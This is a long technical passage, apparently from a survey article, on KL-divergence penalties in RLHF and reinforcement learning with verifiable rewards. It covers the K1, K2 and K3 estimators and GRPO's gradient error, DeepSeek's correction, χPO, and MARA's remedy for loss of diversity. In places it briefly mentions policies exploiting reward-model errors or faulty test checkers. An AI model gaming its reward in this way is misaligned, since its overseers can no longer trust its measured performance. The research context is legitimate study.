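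The silent-teacher experiment shows that a policy can exploit simple patterns in its reference model, but it did not test whether near-optimal strategies are usually simple. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible model of the trusted people assigns, and it gives the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true model of the people is among those plausible models, the new reference never gives an action more probability than the people would, so the policy's KL divergence from the people is no larger than its measured penalty. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference at scale.

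### Coverage and the chi-squared divergence

The objection of Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applies even when the reference model is entirely trustworthy. The reward model learns from comparisons of the reference model's responses, so its average error is small on those responses. What matters is how large the error can be on the policy's responses. The answer depends on a quantity called coverage:

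C = average under π of π(y)/π_ref(y)

If the root-mean-square error of the reward model is ε under the reference model, its average error under the policy is at most ε√C. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so very large ratios raise it much less than they raise C. In the first row of the table above, the policy raises the probability of a group of responses from one in a million to one in ten. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but C is about 10,000, so the limit on the average error is about 100ε.

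Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 in their definition. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can make a response whose reward exceeds the others by R up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as it was. With the chi-squared term, the factor is at most roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln z in the loss, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), with z + ln z, and limits extreme values to keep the loss bounded. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires.

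One example shows how DPO and χPO differ. A safe answer has reward 0.5 and probability 0.5 under the reference model. Two rare answers have probability 0.005 each. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but which is which must be learned from the data. Every other answer has reward 0. In about 13 per cent of datasets of 100 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, and training may favour the wrong one. When that happens with β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare answer a probability of 60 per cent, whereas χPO gives it 3 per cent and the safe answer 93 per cent. With a larger β, DPO gives the bad rare answer less probability but the other zero-reward answers more, and no value of β gets the safe answer above about 83 per cent.

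Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β, χPO does nearly as well as any comparison policy that the data cover. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the coverage of the comparison policy and n is the number of preference comparisons. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy that the method might choose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes RLHF experiments that instead put a chi-squared penalty directly into the PPO loss.

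The χPO guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards and the network can represent the best policy. The ideal β depends on coverage, which developers do not know in advance, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee concerns errors caused by too little data about some responses. It does not protect against a mistake that labellers make consistently, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019, because a reward model that has learned the mistake perfectly counts as having no error.

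## Estimating the penalty from samples, and the gradients that went wrong, 2020–2026

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty measured on generated samples as the most popular way to restrain a policy in RLHF as of 2026. Samples give only an estimate of the divergence, and training also needs its gradient. In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that widely used training code computed a sound estimate of the KL divergence but used the wrong gradient.

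### K1, K2 and K3

The exact divergence between two language models is a sum over all possible responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that there are infinitely many of these and that nobody should expect an efficient exact algorithm for neural models. But a program can easily draw a response y from the policy and look up its probability under both models. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas that need nothing else. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

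K1 = −ln r

K2 = ½ (ln r)²

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

K1 is the log ratio whose average defines KL(π‖π_ref), so it is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. It is noisy, though, because it is negative for many responses. InstructGPT and earlier RLHF projects applied a penalty of β times K1 to each token. K2 is never negative. Its average differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the two models are close.

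K3 adds r − 1 to K1. If the policy gives positive probability to everything the reference model can write, the average of r under the policy is Σ π(y) π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so r − 1 averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. It also tends to be high when K1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise, which makes it what statisticians call a control variate. K3 is never negative because ln r ≤ r − 1, which is also used to prove that KL divergence is never negative.

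For a policy that tosses a fair coin and a reference model that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1, the values are:

| Outcome | r | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Tails | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 1 | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 1.099 | 0.561 | 0.299 |

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.42 times for K2 and K3. Estimating the divergence to within about 10 per cent would therefore take 40,000 samples with K1 and about 200 with K3. K2 was off by only 0.2 per cent on average. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, K2 was 25 per cent too high on average, and the standard deviation of K3 was 1.7 times the true value, only slightly below 2 times for K1. Schulman concluded that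 K3 appeared to be strictly better than K2.

K3 can do much worse than K1 when the policy rarely produces an output that the reference model still produces. Suppose the reference model is a fair coin and the policy is a coin that lands tails with probability one in a thousand. The true divergence is 0.685 nats. K3 is 0.193 for heads and 493 for tails, so its standard deviation for a single toss is 15.6, compared with 0.22 for K1. A sample of 100 tosses usually contains no tails, and the K3 estimate is then 0.193, but if it contains one, the estimate is 5.1.

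Amini and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. To measure its divergence from the original model, they drew 4,000 reviews for each of 512 prompts. With one review per prompt, K1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3, applied to whole reviews, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3's high variance came from rare negative reviews to which the original model assigned fairly high probability, making r enormous. They attribute K3's low average to numerical error in computing r, though missing the rarest reviews in the sample would also lower it. Training code usually applies K3 to one token at a time, where the ratios are less extreme.

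Adding any multiple of r − 1 would keep the estimate unbiased, and the best multiple is the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, divided by the variance of r. For the coin in the table, this is 0.879/0.64 = 1.37, which removes the noise completely. For language models, the divergences and the variance are unknown. When Amini and colleagues estimated the best multiple from 1,000 samples, the resulting KL estimate was unbiased but no less noisy than K1.

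### Why an unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient

Let k(y) stand for any of the three formulas. Its average under the policy is Σ π(y) k(y), and changing the policy's parameters alters both the weights π(y) and the values k(y). By the product rule,

gradient of the average = average of k ∇ln π + average of ∇k

The first term is the score-function gradient from black-box variational inference. The second comes from differentiating the formula itself.

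Training code can use the estimate k in two places, and each gives only one of these terms. If the code subtracts βk from the reward, reinforcement learning treats k as a plain number, which gives the first term. If the code adds βk to the loss, the software differentiates k but treats the sampled text as fixed, which gives the second term. An unbiased k guarantees that the two terms together give the right gradient, but not that either does alone.

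For K1, the second term is the average of ∇ln π, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but no penalty. The reference model does not appear in ∇K1 because its probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters.

Differentiating K2 gives K1 ∇ln π, which is the correct gradient for a single draw. K2 is thus a biased estimate with an unbiased gradient. Differentiating K3 gives (1 − r) ∇ln π. The 1 averages out, and the rest is

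−(average under π of r ∇ln π) = −(average under π_ref of ∇ln π) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

K3 in the loss therefore pulls the policy towards the reference model by reducing the swapped divergence, which is the forward KL.

In the coin example, let p be the policy's probability of heads, now 0.5. The slope of KL(π‖π_ref) with respect to p is ln(0.5/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.1) = −2.197, so raising p reduces the divergence. The two placements give these slopes:

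| Formula | In the reward | In the loss | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −2.197 | 0 | −2.197 |
| K2 | −1.122 | −2.197 | −3.319 |
| K3 | −0.597 | −1.600 | −2.197 |

Using both placements gives the right answer for K1 and K3 but not for K2, whose average is a different quantity.

Tang and Munos (2025) worked out these gradients in June, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They point out that the average gradient from K3 in the loss comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which Schulman had added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the estimate unbiased but double the average gradient. In October, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) again proved that K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss are equivalent, in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*.

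The question mattered because using K3 in the loss had become common. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It also moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss and used K3. Liu and colleagues say that GRPO's developers justified the choice by citing Schulman's post, which recommended K3 for measuring a divergence. Tang and Munos say that the code of two open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, may have similar problems, and they call the resulting penalty a bug rather than a design choice.

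### How hard each formula pulls

K3's gradient also treats over-used and under-used text very differently. Each sampled response contributes ∇ln π multiplied by a coefficient, which is −ln r for the correct gradient and 1 − r for K3 in the loss:

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Correct coefficient | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 2 times | 0.693 | 0.5 |
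| equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −0.693 | −1 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.91 | −999 |

K3's coefficient never exceeds 1 when the policy generates something far more often than the reference model would, but it can be huge and cause an extreme update when the policy samples something it has made very unlikely. Liu and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss, and suggest a penalty with a bounded coefficient where stability matters most.

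One experiment compared K1, K2 and K3 as penalties in the loss, training the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math on about 7,300 problems with β = 0.5. Training with K1 looked almost the same as training with no penalty. K2 and K3 both restrained the policy, but K2 kept it closer to the reference model, with steadier rewards and response lengths. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task.

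K3 in the reward has a worse fault. Since the two placements together give the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), and the loss alone gives that of KL(π_ref‖π), the reward placement must give the gradient of the difference:

KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π)

Penalising this difference encourages the policy to increase the second divergence, which has no upper limit. Suppose that the coin-tossing policy has overshot and gives tails a probability of 0.05, half the reference value. K1 gives tails a penalty of −0.693, which acts as a reward, so training makes tails more common again. K3 gives a penalty of 0.307 for tails and only 0.001 for heads, so training makes tails rarer still. K3 is never negative, which helps when measuring a divergence, but as a penalty it cannot reward the policy for returning to text that it now produces too rarely.

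### A different best policy

With no reward, penalties in both directions lead back to the reference model. With a reward, they lead to different policies. Under the swapped penalty, training maximises

average under π of r(y) − β KL(π_ref‖π)

where r(y) is again the reward. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a constant λ, which keeps the total probability at 1. This gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and so

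π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

Tang and Munos give this formula, in which λ must exceed the highest reward. In the earlier example with three answers, reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, λ is 2.208. The two penalties give these policies:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
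| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

When β is small, the swapped penalty leaves poor answers with much more probability than the usual penalty does. As β falls, that probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the swapped penalty, but exponentially under the usual one.

But the swapped penalty gives little protection against text that the reference model would almost never write. Consider again the nonsense string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference model. Suppose the reward model scores this string 1 and everything else 0, and β = 0.1. Under the usual penalty, the best policy writes the string with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Under the swapped penalty applied to whole responses, the best policy writes it 90 per cent of the time, however small its probability under the reference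 model. Training might never discover such a string, however.

Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in simulations with 100 possible outcomes. When they combined a reward with K3 in the loss, the policy settled near the optimum for the swapped penalty rather than near the tilted distribution. Drawing more samples did not help because the error was in the average gradient rather than in the noise.

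### Later tokens

The chain rule averages each token's divergence over prefixes sampled from the policy, so changing one token's probability also changes the weights on the divergences at later positions. A loss that treats each token separately leaves out this effect, even if it uses K2.

In the earlier two-token example, the policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9. After A the two models have the same distribution, and after B their divergence is 0.511 nats. Raising the probability of A reduces the divergence at the first token, with a slope of −2.197. It also makes B less likely, which reduces the expected divergence at the second token, with a slope of −0.511. The full slope is −2.708, but differentiating a token-by-token loss gives only −2.197.

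Tang and Munos include the second part by multiplying each token's ∇ln π by the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. Earlier log ratios contribute nothing on average, so leaving them out reduces noise. Putting K1 in the reward can do the same thing, because reinforcement learning can credit a token with the rewards that follow it. Liu and colleagues' proof that K1 and K2 are equivalent treats a whole response as a single draw, so it does not extend to K2 applied separately to each token.

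Applying K3 token by token in the loss reduces the forward KL at each position, but over prefixes sampled from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses would use prefixes sampled from the reference model. The gradient of GRPO's penalty is therefore not the gradient of the forward or the reverse KL between whole responses.

How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL, probably because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction when the models are close. They then used on-policy distillation, training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one on text that the smaller model wrote. These two models began far apart, and K3 in the loss hardly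 reduced KL(π‖π_ref). The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient did so faster.

### Four set-ups compared

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of estimator and its placement affect the trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward for correct answers. They put K1 or K3 in the reward or the loss, tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled fresh responses from the current policy for each update.

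| Set-up | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | swapped divergence, token by token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. Qwen was more robust but still became unstable at β = 1. In the stable runs, performance resembled training without a penalty, as expected, because the penalty's gradient averages to zero. Shah and colleagues therefore suspect that the instability came from the noise the penalty adds, which scales with β. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested for both models.

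The most useful comparison in practice is between the two stable set-ups, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss by 6.21 per cent in mathematics and 19.06 per cent in the sciences. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 53 per cent correct would count as 6 per cent. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics, at 15.94 per cent, than in the sciences, at 3.65 per cent. K1 in the reward was consistently better, but the experiments do not show that its advantage is generally larger on unfamiliar tasks.

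Another test supports the view that the gradient matters more than the formula. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen with β = 0.1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes K3's gradient correct. This set-up did better than K3 in the loss alone. It was also the best on the science questions, while K1 in the reward was best in mathematics.

The reason for the advantage is unclear. The policies trained with K3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the reference model, and those trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, as expected from the two directions of KL. Shah and colleagues say that these differences do not explain the gap in performance. The same β can also restrain a policy by different amounts in the two set-ups, and larger values of β made both perform worse. A comparison at equal KL would separate the effect of the KL's direction from that of the penalty's strength.

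### Text from an older policy

So far the responses have come from the current policy, π. In practice, developers often reuse a large batch for several updates, or generate text on some machines while others continue training. The responses then come from an older policy, π_old, so averaging over them no longer estimates an expectation under π.

The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each sample by w = π/π_old. PPO already applies this weight to the reward, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted too. Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the weight. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate of the gradient of its intended objective.

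DeepSeek changed its own method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each token, the corrected penalty is

(π/π_old) × (π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1)

where every probability is conditional on the same earlier tokens. The second factor is K3. The weight corrects for the older policy and also repairs the gradient. The samples now come from π_old, which does not depend on the current parameters, so differentiating inside the average is valid. The derivative for one token is

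w (K3 + 1 − r) ∇ln π = w K1 ∇ln π

This is exactly the gradient of a weighted K1 penalty for every sample, so K3's lower noise as an estimate of the divergence gives no advantage in the gradient. The correction works even when π and π_old are equal and w is 1, because w still has a gradient.

DeepSeek made the change because K3 gives huge coefficients to tokens that have become very unlikely under the policy. It reports that the resulting noisy updates accumulate, reduce the quality of later samples and make training unstable. For a token with probability 0.001 under the old policy, 0.0001 under the current one and 0.1 under the reference model, the original coefficient is −999 and the corrected one is 0.1 × (−6.91) ≈ −0.69.

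The corrected formula still handles each token separately, so it omits each token's effect on later tokens. The beginnings of the responses also still come from the old policy. An exact correction would weight each whole response by its probability ratio, which can vary enormously. If the current policy makes every token in a 500-token response just 1 per cent more likely, the weight is 145. For this reason, Shah and colleagues treat all four of their set-ups as biased when the text is old and compare them by experiment. When they generated and trained at the same time, with responses from policies up to 20 updates old, they found the same two set-ups stable. Both also stabilised some runs that were unstable without a penalty.

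Some PPO libraries use a third formula, which weights ln(π_old/π_ref) by w. Amini and colleagues show that its average is KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old). The subtracted term, KL(π‖π_old), measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the text, which PPO limits separately. At the first update on newly generated text, π equals π_old and the gradient of KL(π‖π_old) is zero, so the formula gives the correct gradient. The formula becomes less accurate with each further update on the same text.

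### Using the whole next-token distribution

K1, K2 and K3 use only the probability of the sampled token, although the policy computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before sampling. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities. They still sample a response, but at each position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up the results. By the chain rule, the average of this sum is the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses.

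Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, which means replacing part of a random estimate with its exact average. The new estimate is never negative and never noisier than K1. In the two-token example, K1 for the whole response is −0.588, 1.022 or 3.219, with a standard deviation of 1.56. The new estimate is 0.511 if the first token is A and 1.022 if it is B, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Both average 0.766. The remaining randomness comes from sampling the first token, which determines what happens next.

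The extra calculation is small compared with running the models, but the code must handle both models' full distributions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 500-token response involves 25 million probabilities per model instead of 500.

On the film reviews, the method reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. Amini and colleagues also derived a matching gradient, which includes the effect of each token on later ones. They ran RLHF training five times with this gradient and five times with the ordinary K1 gradient. Rewards and KL divergences varied considerably between the K1 runs and much less between the others.

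They then trained 18 models with each gradient, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The new gradient produced 76 per cent of these, and 95 per cent of those with a KL divergence below 5 nats. The two gradients have the same average, so the improvement came from reducing noise alone. The experiments used GPT-2 on short reviews, and the benefit for large models writing long chains of reasoning has not yet been measured.

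## Verifiable rewards: dropping the penalty, and the loss of diversity, 2024–2026

Software can often check an answer in mathematics or programming by comparing it with a known result or running the code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check as the reward, typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so it needs no learned reward model. It became the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Some developers then dropped the KL penalty that RLVR had kept from RLHF.

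### How GRPO uses a checked answer

GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same problem, converts rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about which responses are better.

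Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the reward but not the KL penalty. When two of eight responses are correct, the division has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.433. When one or seven are correct, the factor is 0.331. The penalty is therefore relatively weak on problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

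### The case for dropping the penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO from 2025, have no KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty guards against an unreliable reward model, but an exact checker is reliable on all responses, so this reason no longer applies. The developers also expected long reasoning to differ greatly from the starting model's text. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) reports that they considered the penalty unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. Dropping it also removes the need to run the frozen reference model.

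A policy can become fully correct without moving far from the reference model, which weakens the argument about distance. If the reference model solves a problem with probability A, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of −ln A from the reference model. That is 2.3 nats for a problem the reference model solves one time in ten, and 6.9 nats for one it solves one time in a thousand. Actual training usually moves the policy further than necessary. But DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, at which even 100 nats would subtract only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, and a penalty this small hardly prevents a policy from learning to reason at length.

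The argument about reliability depends on the checker, because a set of tests may accept a wrong program and a policy can learn to exploit such errors. *SAGE* responds to this concern by reshaping the reference model instead of discarding it. It also argues that an ordinary penalty can concentrate learning on the ways of reasoning that already dominate.

### What happened without it

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model scored the general requests using a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength of the KL penalty varied by domain, and that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none could improve performance. This fits the argument that the penalty matters less when the reward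 is reliable, since mathematical answers are among the easiest to check.

DeepSeek kept another safeguard based on KL divergence. It excluded a failed response from training if the policy had moved too far from the version that generated it, as measured by the average log ratio per token. Like a trust region, this safeguard does not keep the policy near its starting point.

The clearest case of harm from removing a KL term comes from *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026). Kaddour trained a small Transformer to transform short strings of two symbols, rewarding it only when the whole output was right. For strings of seven symbols, GRPO's error rate was 14.5 per cent with the KL term and 66.6 per cent without it. For strings of eight, the rates were 27.6 and 92.5 per cent. Kaddour concludes that the KL term is the main stabiliser of GRPO when successes are rare. The same distinction matters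 here, because this term measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the samples, not from a frozen starting model. The experiment therefore supports limiting each update, but provides little evidence about the RLHF penalty.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math, trained with DAPO. Its reward on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked after about 140 training steps and then fell. The same checker graded both sets of problems, so the policy was learning habits that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones, rather than exploiting a faulty reward.

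They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference model. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only postponed the decline seen in unpenalised training, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance fall quickly.

Huang and colleagues blame the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. As β increased, the reverse KL from the checkpoint shrank much faster than the forward KL, which suggests that the policy kept only some of the checkpoint's solutions. However, their main runs used K3 in the loss, and K3's gradient at each token behaves like that of forward KL. Runs with K2, which has the gradient of reverse KL at each token, showed the same pattern. The direction of the penalty may therefore matter less than they suggest.

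### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually measure the loss of variety by comparing two scores. pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the reported score is the average over problems. Suppose that one model solves every problem 20 per cent of the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the better pass@1, 50 per cent against 20. With 16 attempts the first model reaches 97 per cent and the second is still at 50.

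A high pass@k is useful when a checker can pick the correct answer out of many attempts. It also matters for further training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct responses that the policy sometimes produces. It is an incomplete measure of variety, since a model that writes the same correct proof every time scores 100 per cent. A fall in pass@k means that the model has become less likely to solve some problems even once in k attempts.

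Yang Yue and colleagues drew attention to such falls in 2025, and later work found more. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on the Bird benchmark. GRPO without a KL penalty raised accuracy from 42.4 to 58.5 per cent when the model always chose its most probable next token. But pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, fell from 75.0 to 67.7 per cent.

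The fall does not always happen. When the same researchers trained models on mathematics, Llama's average pass@k across seven tests fell from 55.1 to 51.8 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Math's rose from 65.4 to 67.7 per cent. Qwen's score did fall by about 7 percentage points on each of the two AIME competitions, a difference of two problems out of 30.

### When the best policy has little variety

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the natural explanation for the loss of diversity, that a mode-seeking reverse KL penalty narrows the policy, applies only to models too simple to match their target. They therefore examine whether the target itself, the tilted distribution π*, gives high probability to all the good answers.

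The tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model produces a common correct solution with probability 0.099, a rare correct one with probability 0.001, and otherwise fails. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. Both are about ten times as probable as before, but the common solution is still 99 times as probable as the rare one.

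If the rewards differ, a small β greatly exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Such gaps can easily arise because developers often add other terms to the reward for correctness. DeepSeek-V3.2's rewards for reasoning include a penalty for length and a bonus for keeping to one language. With a small β, a slightly shorter correct solution can displace all the others. The optimal policy for the developers' objective then collapses onto one answer, and better optimisation would only bring the trained policy closer to that collapse.

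GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the reference model. The formula predicts that the best policy switches its preference at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty and any β above zero, the best policy gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does. This is presented as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to be the opposite conclusion, but an answer with a probability of one in 22,000 adds no useful variety.

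Swapping the direction of the penalty, to β KL(π_ref‖π), does not solve the problem either. Under the best policy, answers with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, and differences in reward still shift the odds, though less sharply. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.99, their probabilities with β = 0.001 become about 95 and 5 per cent. The odds are 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, but still lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A forward KL in the objective therefore does not guarantee the mass-covering behaviour of maximum likelihood.

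This account explains why RLVR fails to promote rare correct answers, but not why pass@k falls. With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is greater than 1. This raises the chance of success on each problem, and therefore pass@k for every k. If pass@k falls with this reward on problems like those in training, the policy has not reached the tilted distribution or has not generalised from it.

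### Rewarding rare correct answers more

If the target lacks variety, one remedy is to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the rewards, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and finds the one most probable under the reference model, z. The reward of every response y above the threshold then becomes

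r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The bonus for a rare response offsets its low reference probability, so the new target makes all good responses equally probable. In the example with odds of 99 to 1, the rare solution needs a bonus of β ln 99, which is 0.46 for β = 0.1 and 0.0046 for β = 0.001.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, giving both answers a reward of 1. With the usual objective, all but one of the runs, across a range of β, ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but some settled on 2. The best policy for the usual objective has one fixed ratio of 1s to 2s. Runs that settled on different numbers cannot all have reached it, so something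 in the training process must also have reduced variety.

On open-ended chat requests, the gains were smaller. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained against one reward model and scored with another. On a measure of how many distinct kinds of answer it gave, the model scored 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. The second reward model's scores were 1.32, 1.45 and 1.60, in the same order. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve, and every trained model scored lower on it than the original model.

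In drug design, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than a leading method, for example 6,834 against 6,569 on one task. It was not consistently better at finding molecules with different overall structures.

Giving every good response equal probability is also a strange goal for long texts. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts both a clean solution and the same solution with random words inserted. There are far more texts of the second kind, so a policy that matched the MARA target exactly would mostly write them. The usual target avoids this by keeping the reference model's odds, which favor clean text. Such texts may never come up in training, but the example shows that the reference odds are often worth keeping.

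*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising average reward, a cause that a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Like MARA, this method favours rare successes. A KL penalty then only determines how closely the policy also follows the reference model.

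### A target the policy cannot reach

Dymetman's explanation for falling pass@k does not depend on unequal rewards. When the reward is 1 or 0, many policies are always correct. One might always give the same correct answer, while another keeps all the variety of the reference model's correct answers. Average reward alone cannot distinguish them. With a KL penalty, as β falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches one of these policies, the reference model restricted to its correct answers. This filtered model is also GDC's target when every text must satisfy a constraint.

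If the reference model is correct with probability A, the share of correct answers under the tilted distribution is

A e^(1/β)/(1 − A + A e^(1/β))

For 90 per cent of answers to be correct, β must be 0.23 if the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it solves it half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the share of correct answers they want and calculate β from it, because the same β leads to different shares with different reference models.

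A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model, and then it matters how the objective ranks the alternatives. Dymetman gives an example with five outcomes, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The other candidates are a policy that always gives the first answer, a near copy of the filtered model that makes mistakes 7 per cent of the time, and a lopsided policy, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). The last two columns give the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

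| Policy | Share correct | KL from reference, nats | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
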